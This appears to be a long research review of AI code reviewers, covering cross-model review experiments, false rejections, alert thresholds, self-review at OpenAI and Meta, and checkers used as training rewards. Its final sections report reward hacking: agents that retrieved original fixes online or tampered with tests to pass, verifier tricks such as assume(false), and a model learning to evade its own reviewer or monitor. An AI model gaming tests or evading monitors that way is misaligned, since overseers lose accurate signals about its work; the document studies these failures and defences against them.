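| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |

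Reviews by Codex and Claude both significantly improved Codex's drafts. Each additional problem solved cost about $0.95 with Codex as reviewer and $1.40 with Claude. Claude's own review did not improve its drafts, and Codex's review lowered their score by 8.6 points, a drop that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The best result for a Codex draft was 89.7%, which was slightly below Claude's result alone and cost about twice as much. On these problems, a team with access to both models would have done better to have Claude write the program and skip the review.

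Many of the broken drafts came from unnecessary rewriting. On one problem, Claude had written a correct program that kept a sorted list of numbers to find a running median. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. The prompt may have encouraged such rewrites, since it asked Codex to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and required a whole program every time. A reviewer that only commented could not have broken the code itself, although the author might have broken it by following a bad comment.

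### The reviewer's ability and its difference from the author

The 89.7% is not enough to conclude that a different model notices what the author overlooks, because the two models also differed in ability. Claude, which reviewed Codex's drafts, had solved more of the problems alone than Codex, which reviewed Claude's. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the direction of review from this gap. Their design can show what adding a particular reviewer does to a particular author's drafts, but not how much of the effect comes from the reviewer's ability and how much from its being a different model.

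The table gives some reason to favour ability. Programs that Claude reviewed passed about 90% of the time whoever wrote the draft, while those that Codex reviewed passed about 84%. The pass rate varied much more with the reviewer than with the author. That makes sense if a reviewer that must return a program partly solves the problem again, using the draft as a hint.

Comparing the two mixed pairs with the two same-model pairs roughly cancels the difference in ability, because each group contains one set of drafts and one set of reviews from each model. The mixed pairs passed 200 of 232 times and the same-model pairs passed 204 of 232. These results show no sign that a different reviewer helped, but a difference of four passes is well within chance, and Claude's drafts left little room for improvement.

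The gap between the two models may not be a stable difference in ability. On the contest problems in VeriContest, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code 97.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 95.4%. Those problems may have been easier, but the order is the reverse of the one in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. One of Claude's recorded "fixes" in that experiment only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test program from reading Codex's answer. If many of Codex's 33 failures were like this, almost any second pass would have helped.

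A better design would use a reviewer that is as capable as the author but comes from a different model family. Alternatively, it could keep the reviewer fixed and change the author, as Cuadron and Gupta did when they had ten models review one another's programs.

### A fresh session or a different model

The easiest way to separate a reviewer from an author is to start a new session, so that the same model reviews the code without the conversation in which it wrote it. This should help if the model sticks to its earlier reasoning because that reasoning is still in its context, but if the model misinterprets the task itself, it will probably do so again in the new session.

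Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the two remedies on 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed the texts in the original session and in fresh ones, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models also reviewed them.

A fresh session was not significantly better than the original one. It found 27.1% of the planted errors, compared with 28.3% for the original, but reported somewhat fewer findings that matched no planted error. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 28.6%, compared with 27.1%. The comparison changes two things at once, because the fresh session also lacked the request for the text.

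Song then combined pairs of reviews and counted an error as found if either review found it. One GPT-5.4 review failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers only 29 texts.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two fresh Claude reviews | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh Claude review and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two GPT-5.4 reviews, 29 texts | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
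| One fresh Claude review and one by GPT-5.4, same 29 texts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair found significantly more errors than two Claude reviews, but not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from GPT-5.4 reviewing these texts well. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Pairing the best of them with GPT-5.4 added a review that found 64 errors, while pairing it with another Claude run added one that found at most 37.

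Song also reports an *overlap* of 41.2% between Claude and GPT-5.4. This figure comes from dividing the errors that both found by the errors that at least one found:

| | GPT-5.4 found | GPT-5.4 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed | 29 | 65 |

Together the two models found 35 + 21 + 29 = 85 errors. Both found 35 of these (41.2%), and only one model found each of the other 50, so the models complement each other. But they also tend to miss the same errors. Both missed 65, when we would expect about 54 (94 × 86 / 150) if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3.

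Across all runs, the errors found by two Claude sessions overlapped by 52% on average, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4. The difference is modest, and overlap is an imperfect measure of shared blind spots because it also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds. If one reviewer finds 40 errors and another finds only 10 of those, their overlap is 25%, even though the second finds nothing new.

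Song acknowledges several weaknesses that make the result less secure. An automatic matcher scored the findings, and nobody checked its scoring by hand. It could count a finding that named the right line but gave the wrong explanation. The texts were in Korean and the matcher searched for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the original output, and had to exclude one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the record files.

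For code, however, the same model scored higher than a different one. In single reviews of the ten pieces of code, a fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 reached 37.2% with the original request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials. Ten pieces of code are too few to establish that the same model is the better reviewer, but the results don't support a rule that a different model is better either.

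### When the less critical reviewer seems blind

Dong tested a commercial-style rule that the reviewer must come from a different company than the author. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the author, GPT-5.6-terra flagged 33 of the 110 faulty programs in eight readings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as the author, flagged four.

This looks like a strong case for the rule until one includes the correct programs. Sonnet flagged 3.3% of them and GPT-5.6-terra 16.0%. These figures count only findings that the reviewer labelled serious enough to block the change. When Dong counted every finding, the order reversed:

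| Reviewer | Faulty, blocking findings | Correct, blocking findings | Faulty, any finding | Correct, any finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet raised objections to more programs but rarely classed those objections as blocking. Its settings also made it give nearly the same answer each time, so eight readings were little more informative than one. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Sonnet misses the same faults as Haiku. When all findings are counted, blocking or not, both reviewers flagged faulty programs about 1.8 times as often as correct ones.

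A comparison between two OpenAI models gives better evidence about ability, since both come from a different company than the code's author. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than GPT-5.6-terra and about the same share of the correct ones. Dong had not planned this comparison, and Astra also used more reasoning, but the result suggests that a better reviewer can find more faults without raising more false alarms.

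### Correct code that reviewers reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how close models come to rejecting every program, which would catch every fault but also reject all correct code. They took over 700 small Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked five models whether a program met its description. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for a corrected program as well if the answer was no.

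The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on two of the three benchmarks.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | HumanEval: with explanation | HumanEval: with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | MBPP: with explanation | MBPP: with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
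| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The models usually accepted fewer buggy programs too, but this gain could be far smaller than the increase in rejected correct programs. On MBPP, switching GPT-4o from the shortest prompt to the longest cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

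Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the reason given. In 48% the reason was a supposed logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% were based on a requirement that the description didn't contain, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary, and 12% on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since the short descriptions can allow more than one interpretation and the benchmark accepts only one.

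They also tried using a script to check the rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, the script ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and gave the same outputs, the script reversed the rejection. The average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. But the benchmark's tests had already determined which programs counted as correct. A team with tests that good would need the reviewer less, and running them makes the check dynamic rather than static.

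### Newer reviewers, and the order of the answer

These five models are old, and the best current ones do much better, at least on short hardware designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair had one correct module and one buggy one, and most of the bugs were real mistakes by language models. Each model reviewed one module at a time, with the specification but without a simulator.

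| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

Eleven of the twelve models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules. They differed mainly in how many correct modules they rejected. The modules had at most 134 lines, and many of the correct versions had been public long enough to appear in training data, so Haiku's result does not indicate how well it would check a change that spans a large project.

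Mahmud also found a likely reason for some of the trouble with detailed prompts. By default, the reviewers gave their verdict before their reasons. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it. In one case, Gemma 4 labeled a module correct, then wrote that it was buggy and computed the wrong logical function.

In Mahmud's test, asking for a step-by-step check and a reason before the verdict raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. GPT-4.1 went from 70% to 86%. Asking for the step-by-step check after the verdict made the answers three times as long and slightly less accurate. Models that already reason at length before they answer changed little. The longest prompt in Jin and Chen's study asked for the verdict first, so their result is good evidence against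 asking for faults and fixes after a snap judgement, but weak evidence against letting a reviewer reason first.

Three models each reviewed every module five times. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the modules, and the majority of its five answers was no more accurate than a single answer. These verdicts were far more repeatable than those in Dong's and Kwon's experiments, but the models also repeated their mistakes. A vote among three models from different companies reached 97.4% accuracy, the same as the best single model.

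A model can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason, though 94% of the correct rejections identified the real defect. The exceptions came mostly from models that rejected a lot of code. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they cited a valid language construct as the defect and did not mention the reset, so an author who followed either review would change the wrong line.

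Reviewers catch planted bugs more often than real ones, so tests that use planted bugs overstate how well reviewers perform. On 42 designs that had both a real bug and an artificial one, Mahmud's twelve reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 cases and the artificial one in nine of 504. Song and Kwon used planted errors, so their recall figures may be higher than they would be for natural mistakes.

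Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger gap, with the best model's F1 falling from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real changes. The second figure may be inaccurate because a script inferred the locations of the real bugs from the lines that developers later changed, which can include unrelated edits. The paper also reports that two models' combined findings had lower recall than one of the models alone, which is impossible if the combination keeps everything that either found. This problem also makes its conclusion that models largely detect the same bugs unreliable.

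### Faults that the task description leaves open

Some misses have more to do with the task description than with the reviewer. In Dong's experiment on Python functions, the first three reviewers missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs on every reading. Two models then judged whether the task description settled what the program should have done on the failing test, and they agreed that it did not in 44 of the 57 cases.

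One of the judges was the agent that ran the study, and no person checked the labels. An open question also doesn't always lead to a miss, because additional reviewers flagged some of these programs. But the finding fits the ambiguous angle test in the anti-missile program, where a second reader of the specification could have interpreted it the same way the author did.

Adding the missing information seems to help more directly. For 32 selected faulty programs, Dong compared reviews based on the original description with reviews based on a clarified one. The share of faults correctly diagnosed was 28 percentage points higher with the clarified description. The result is promising but needs a larger experiment, because the programs came from only 19 problems and the probability of such a result by chance was about 6% on the strictest test.

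## Checkers in daily use: when an alert is worth raising

In a review experiment, a false alarm is one wrong answer in a table. In a working team, somebody has to stop, read the code and find out that nothing is wrong with it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how they weighed this cost when they trained the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They want alerts that make this quantity as large as possible:

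```
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

As a made-up example, suppose that checking any alert takes 5 minutes, a true alert saves 60 minutes of later repair, and a false one wastes another 10 minutes. An alert that is right with probability `p` is then worth 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p), or 70p − 15 minutes. That is positive if `p` is above 15/70, or about 21%, so an alert can be worth raising even if it is wrong three times out of four.

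The threshold depends on how much time the fault would waste and how long the alert takes to check. For a fault that would take eight hours to repair, it falls to 3%. A misspelt comment that might waste four minutes of a reader's time is not worth reporting even if the reviewer is certain, because checking the alert takes five. Checking can also take much longer than expected, and even a true alert gains nothing if it takes an hour to check and saves an hour. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described doubting some of Codex's comments and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right.

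Johnson's rule for Lint, that doubtful messages are acceptable only in proportion to the real bugs they uncover, did not set a threshold. The formula gives one, but only after someone has estimated its inputs. Johnson's worry about credibility affects the last term, because a false alarm that makes a developer likely to skip the next alert wastes more than ten minutes. If it wastes 60 minutes, the threshold rises from 21% to 54%.

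### What a high threshold misses

Take a reviewer with 170 possible alerts about a month's changes. Ten of them are 90% likely to be right, 20 are 50% likely, 40 are 25% likely and 100 are 5% likely. On average, 34 of the 170 point to real faults. With the original costs, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Alerts raised | Number | Right | Precision | Faults not reported | Net benefit |
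|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% | 25 | 480 minutes |
| 50% and above | 30 | 19 | 63% | 15 | 880 minutes |
| 25% and above | 70 | 29 | 41% | 5 | 980 minutes |
| All | 170 | 34 | 20% | 0 | −170 minutes |

The team that accepts only near-certain alerts has the best precision, but it misses 20 faults that were worth reporting. Trębacz and colleagues knowingly made a milder version of this choice. They accepted "modestly reduced recall" because developers bypass a noisy tool, and an unused reviewer finds no faults. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex posts only problems in its two highest priority classes, P0 and P1, on GitHub. Developers can't complain about the alerts it withholds because they don't see them, just as Lint's users rarely noticed its misses.

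This calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that the reviewer accurately estimates how likely each alert is to be right, but alerts it rates at 90% may be right half the time. The second is that silence has a value of zero, which is correct only if people read the code as carefully after a silent review as they would have without any reviewer. If they read it less carefully, silence has a negative value, and the threshold for raising an alert should be lower.

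### Codex reviews Codex

Codex's reviewer can read the whole repository and run code, so it is not purely a static checker. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

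The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Both figures are well above 21%, but they measure how often people acted on an alert, not precision, because an author can follow a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The seven-point gap is also hard to interpret, since the reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or people may put less work into pull requests they didn't write.

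Trębacz and colleagues also varied the number of tokens the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the author model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems in a test set. But with fewer tokens, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test set came from an earlier reviewer's comments, which people had confirmed, so it could not include any fault that the earlier reviewer had missed. If successive versions of the reviewer miss the same kinds of faults, recall measured this way will be too high.

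The author and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. OpenAI accepts this for several reasons. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, but one well-chosen check may be enough to show that a change is wrong, so the same model can find faults in work it could not have got right the first time. Improvements to the model should also benefit both tasks. The reviewer also seemed to remain about as useful on Codex's code as on people's, which Trębacz and colleagues take as a sign that sharing a model has not meaningfully weakened the reviewer.

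That last reason is the weakest, because the comparison covers only faults that the reviewer noticed. If Codex misunderstands a library both when it writes a function and when it reviews it, it makes no comment, and the fault is counted in neither the 46% nor the 53%. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, unlike a comparison of comments, used programs known to be wrong, and the GPT models accepted far more of their own wrong programs than of other authors'. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix. That is more relevant, because a later fix can reveal a fault the reviewer missed, but they give no numbers and had no comparison group.

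They call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could begin to treat a clean review as a guarantee. In the talk, Trębacz said that people had already started to rely on the reviewer in this way, though the number of problems that got through was not yet alarming. She also warned that a model could learn to write code that its own reviewer does not catch. OpenAI does not measure this directly but watches for it with the same comparison of comments.

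Newer figures are mostly about giving the reviewer more information. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its weekly number of pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, and that the reviewer could now use a repository's own rules from `AGENTS.md`. In OpenAI's own test, written rules raised the reviewer's coverage of project-specific checks from 58% to 98% (*Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md*, 2026). As with the checker in Wynter's study, the gain depends on somebody knowing the rules and writing them down.

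### 208,145 reviews by the same product

Like OpenAI, other companies have one product both write and review code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signatures that coding agents leave, such as account names and lines in the description. They found 2.83 million pull requests by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI product. The product that wrote the code reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269 (some pull requests had both). The number of such pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third.

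GitHub's Copilot accounts for most of the self-review, with 166,442 pull requests that it both wrote and reviewed.

| Author | Pull requests with an AI review | Reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |

These counts are lower bounds because they omit agents that leave no signature. A person may also have reviewed any of these pull requests. One product can run several models, and different products can run the same model, so the 45,269 reviews by a different product may include some in which a model reviewed its own code.

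Of the four products with enough reviews of both their own and others' pull requests, three commented more on their own. Copilot averaged 2.35 comments on its own and 1.49 on others', and Devin and Amazon Q had similar differences. Codex averaged about 0.9 on both. Comment counts don't measure the faults found, so these differences don't show that products are stricter with themselves. If 10% of Copilot's comments on its own pull requests were right, and half of those on others', it would find about 0.24 faults per pull request in its own and 0.75 in others'. The real shares are unknown because the records don't list the faults in each pull request. The changes also differed in size, language and project, and most of the gap comes from a minority of pull requests with very many comments.

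The breakdown of comments by type has the same problem. CodeRabbit, which only reviews code, labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions to restructure code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. Claude Code may write code that needs more restructuring, or people may use it for larger changes.

### Either may object, or both must

Trębacz also said in the talk that a model reviewer should complement fixed analysers instead of repeating their checks. Two checkers can be combined in two basic ways, which have opposite effects. Suppose each checker misses 40% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones, and their errors are independent.

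| Arrangement | Faulty changes missed | False alarms on correct changes |
|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 40% | 10% |
| Alert if either objects | 16% | 19% |
| Alert only if both object | 64% | 1% |

If the checkers tend to miss the same faults, the 16% is too low and the 64% too high. The second figure can't be lower than 40%, though, because a fault that the first checker misses never reaches the second. A team that has too many false alarms will want an alert only when both checkers object, while one that worries about misses will want an alert when either does.

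Using a model to sort an analyser's alerts is an example of the arrangement in which both must flag a problem. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) demonstrates this by using Semgrep, with five rules, and Bandit to scan five files from two deliberately vulnerable web applications. A manager agent sends each alert to a specialist in injection, authentication or configuration, and a validator then confirms the alert, dismisses it or leaves it for a person. An ordinary Python script checks that each alert was reviewed exactly once and refers to a scanned file.

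The agents confirmed six of the ten alerts, dismissed two and left two open. One of the dismissed alerts concerned a Java method that pastes an ID into a database query. A few lines earlier, the method rejects any ID containing anything but digits, and digits can't change the query. Semgrep's rule had matched the pasted text, while the model also took the earlier check into account. In one of the open cases, a program pastes a coupon code into a query after calling a validation function. The function's rules might have blocked an attack, but they were in a file the agents didn't have. The script keeps such an alert open even if the validating model finds no problem, because the model might wrongly dismiss a true alert.

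Ten alerts without an independent answer key aren't enough to measure how accurate the sorting is. By default, the manager, the specialists and the supposedly independent validator all run on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may make the same mistakes.

These agents' instructions limit them to judging the alerts they receive, so none of them looks for faults that the scanners missed. Even a perfect agent could only remove false alarms. On SecEvalPlus, where Lunghi and colleagues ran the same two scanners, nearly all the insecure programs would still have no alert. Finding those would take a model that reads the whole program.

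### Review comments that become rules

The two methods can also be combined in the other direction, by turning a review comment on one change into a rule for later ones. GA technologies, a Japanese property company, does this with a system called Kleene, which developers run on their own code before opening a pull request. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to Kleene's rules.

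Kleene tries to keep only comments that a model would not have made anyway. It hides a human reviewer's comment and has a model review the same change up to three times. If the model never makes the same point, Kleene drafts a rule from the comment. It then tests the rule on the original change and on an invented example, and rewrites the rule until the model flags the problem in both. Neither test includes code that the model should not flag, so a rule can pass and still cause false alarms. The rules are written in prose and a model decides when they apply, so they don't give repeatable results as a Semgrep rule does.

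Over 65 days, 464 rules were in place while the reviewer that uses them ran.

| Stage | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could have been used | 464 | 100% |
| Named as the reason for a possible comment | 259 | 55.8% |
| Named in a comment that Kleene did not withhold | 195 | 42.0% |
| Followed by a recorded code change | 94 | 20.3% |

The reviewer produced 1,799 possible comments based on these rules and suppressed 906 of them itself. To report a problem, it must judge that the problem could cause a fault or future work and affects others who write the same pattern, and that the reasons would persuade the developer. This is another high threshold, and nobody measured how many of the suppressed comments were right. It is also impossible to tell from the records why 205 rules were never named. The situation may not have come up again, or the reviewer may have failed to open the right rule.

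Asada and colleagues give good reasons not to choose which rules to keep by how often the reviewer names them. They took 12 rules and read 79 further comments that named them. Forty-five asked for no change, and 27 of those stated that the rule did apply. One such comment named a rule about repeated code, but the reviewer decided that a note and a linked issue already dealt with the repetition.

The rules also contained much that the human reviewers had not written. Of 56 clauses cited as reasons in later comments, two appeared explicitly in the original discussion, 38 added conditions to something in it, and 16 had no identified source. In one case, a reviewer had only suggested a maximum and minimum for the number of IDs in a list. The rule added that, without a limit, work that grows with the list can overload the system. Two months later, Kleene cited that explanation when objecting to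 a notification inside a loop. The objection may well have been right, but the reasoning came from the model. A team that mistakes such a rule for a record of its own experience will overestimate the checker's independence.

Rewriting the discussion as a rule may be unnecessary. In a small experiment, a model reviewed ten constructed changes that each contained a problem. It reported three of the problems without any extra information, eight with the original discussion and ten with the extracted rule. The difference between eight and ten could be due to chance. On five other changes, to which an exception applied, the model wrongly flagged four with the discussion and two with the rule, which stated the exception. That difference could also be due to chance, but quick human comments tend to leave out exceptions.

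### Changes that no person reads

At Meta, a clean report can put code into use without any human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, which the company built because agents were producing changes faster than people could read them. For most changes that a model has written, three kinds of check must all pass:

1. Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as open-source projects, and accept only approved sources of changes.
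2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source's record, only the safest 20% or 50% of changes continue.
3. A model reviewer reads the code. It must put every part of the change into a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

In RADAR, any check can object to a change, and a person then reviews it. The model reviewer's high threshold of 8 out of 10 applies to approving a change, not to raising an alert. Codex's reviewer stays silent when it is unsure, whereas RADAR's sends the change to a person. They differ because Codex's false alarms use up a developer's patience, while RADAR's only lead to the review that the change would have had anyway. A miss is worse under RADAR than under Codex, because nobody else may look at the change.

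A *codemod* is a program that makes the same kind of edit throughout the code. If it is fully deterministic, its edits can skip the model reviewer, because people can approve the codemod once and then trust each edit. They can't do this with a language model, whose next change may be unlike the ones they reviewed.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the codebase. Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and their rate of production incidents was one fiftieth that of other changes. These figures don't measure how good the checking is, because RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one (60/10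 divided by 40/90) before any reviewer had read either. The study can't separate the effect of this selection from the model reviewer's contribution, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the assignment was not random.

They also conclude that safety did not get worse when they relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. But they report reversals and incidents for all the changes together, not separately for the periods before and after the limit was relaxed. The reported saving in time is unclear too. Median time in review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. The median time to close a change is reported to have fallen by "over 330%", which is impossible because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

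### Checkers as a training reward

Companies also use checkers to train the models that write the code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a checker used for training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. There is no developer who could lose trust in it. It can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted.

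OpenAI warns against using the same checker to train a code-writing model and to review code for developers. A model trained to pass an over-sensitive checker may write overly cautious or stylised code, and developers stop using an over-sensitive reviewer. OpenAI therefore trains the deployed reviewer as a separate task.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, shows that the right setting for a checker depends on how the training uses its scores, so "over-sensitive" is not always best. *Rejection sampling* collects many attempts and trains the model only on those that the checker accepts. If attempts are plentiful, the checker can reject good ones with little harm, but should rarely accept a bad one. If they are scarce, it must also keep enough good ones. Reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, so the checker has to rank good attempts above bad ones. Suppose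 two of four attempts are correct, but a strict checker finds some fault in all four and rejects them. Each objection may be justified, but every attempt gets the same reward, so the model can't learn which were better.

The Qwen Team tested rejection sampling on tasks that require a whole project. Training on 9,139 attempts that a checking model had scored at least 8 gave a benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of attempts chosen at random. Training for longer on all 19,050 attempts gave 24.8. The checker therefore improved the score when the amount of data was fixed, but doubling the data and training for longer improved it slightly more.

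Some of the evaluator's failures in this work are relevant wherever author and checker are separated. The evaluator sometimes repaired the author's code before scoring it, ran the author's own tests instead of writing new ones, or excused failed tests because it considered the author's different behaviour acceptable. In these cases it did the author's job, even though its program, session and instructions were all separate from the author's.

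### When the author learns the checker's gaps

A checker that misses a fault during training rewards the model for it and makes the model more likely to repeat it, whereas a deployed reviewer's miss lets one fault through. In an example from the Qwen Team, agents were rewarded for passing tests when repairing bugs from real projects, but some looked up the original repair online or tampered with the tests. In one analysis, agents retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. Training on test results alone therefore encourages agents to look for ready-made solutions.

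The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and lowers the reward when it finds a known shortcut. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Training | Passed without a known shortcut | Passed with a known shortcut | Passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
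| Tests and monitor | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

The monitored model does worse on test results alone, but 20 points better once the known shortcuts are excluded. However, the same monitor guided the training and measured the result, as Bandit did in the repair loop by Blyth and colleagues, so a shortcut it does not recognise counts as a legitimate solution. The team tries to limit this by having another agent look for new shortcuts during training and adding them to the monitor's list.

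Static checking was particularly easy to exploit. One set of checkers judged web pages by their source code and static screenshots, and the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A checker that clicked through the running page did not have this problem, and models trained with it did better on the test tasks.

Even a formal verifier may need a second check in training. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a program verifier supplies the reward, but an integrity audit can overrule it. Without the audit, training could reward tricks such as the empty-list sort or `assume(false)`. Training raised the success rate on held-out DafnyBench verification tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%.

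The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the model improves, so the checker has to change as the model does. A fixed analyser can therefore become less independent of the model over time. If a model trains against Semgrep's rules, it may learn to write safer code, but it may also learn which unsafe code the rules don't match. An empty Semgrep report would then be weaker evidence of safety for everything the model writes, not only for code that has been through a repair loop. A team could guard against this by keeping some of its checks out of training.
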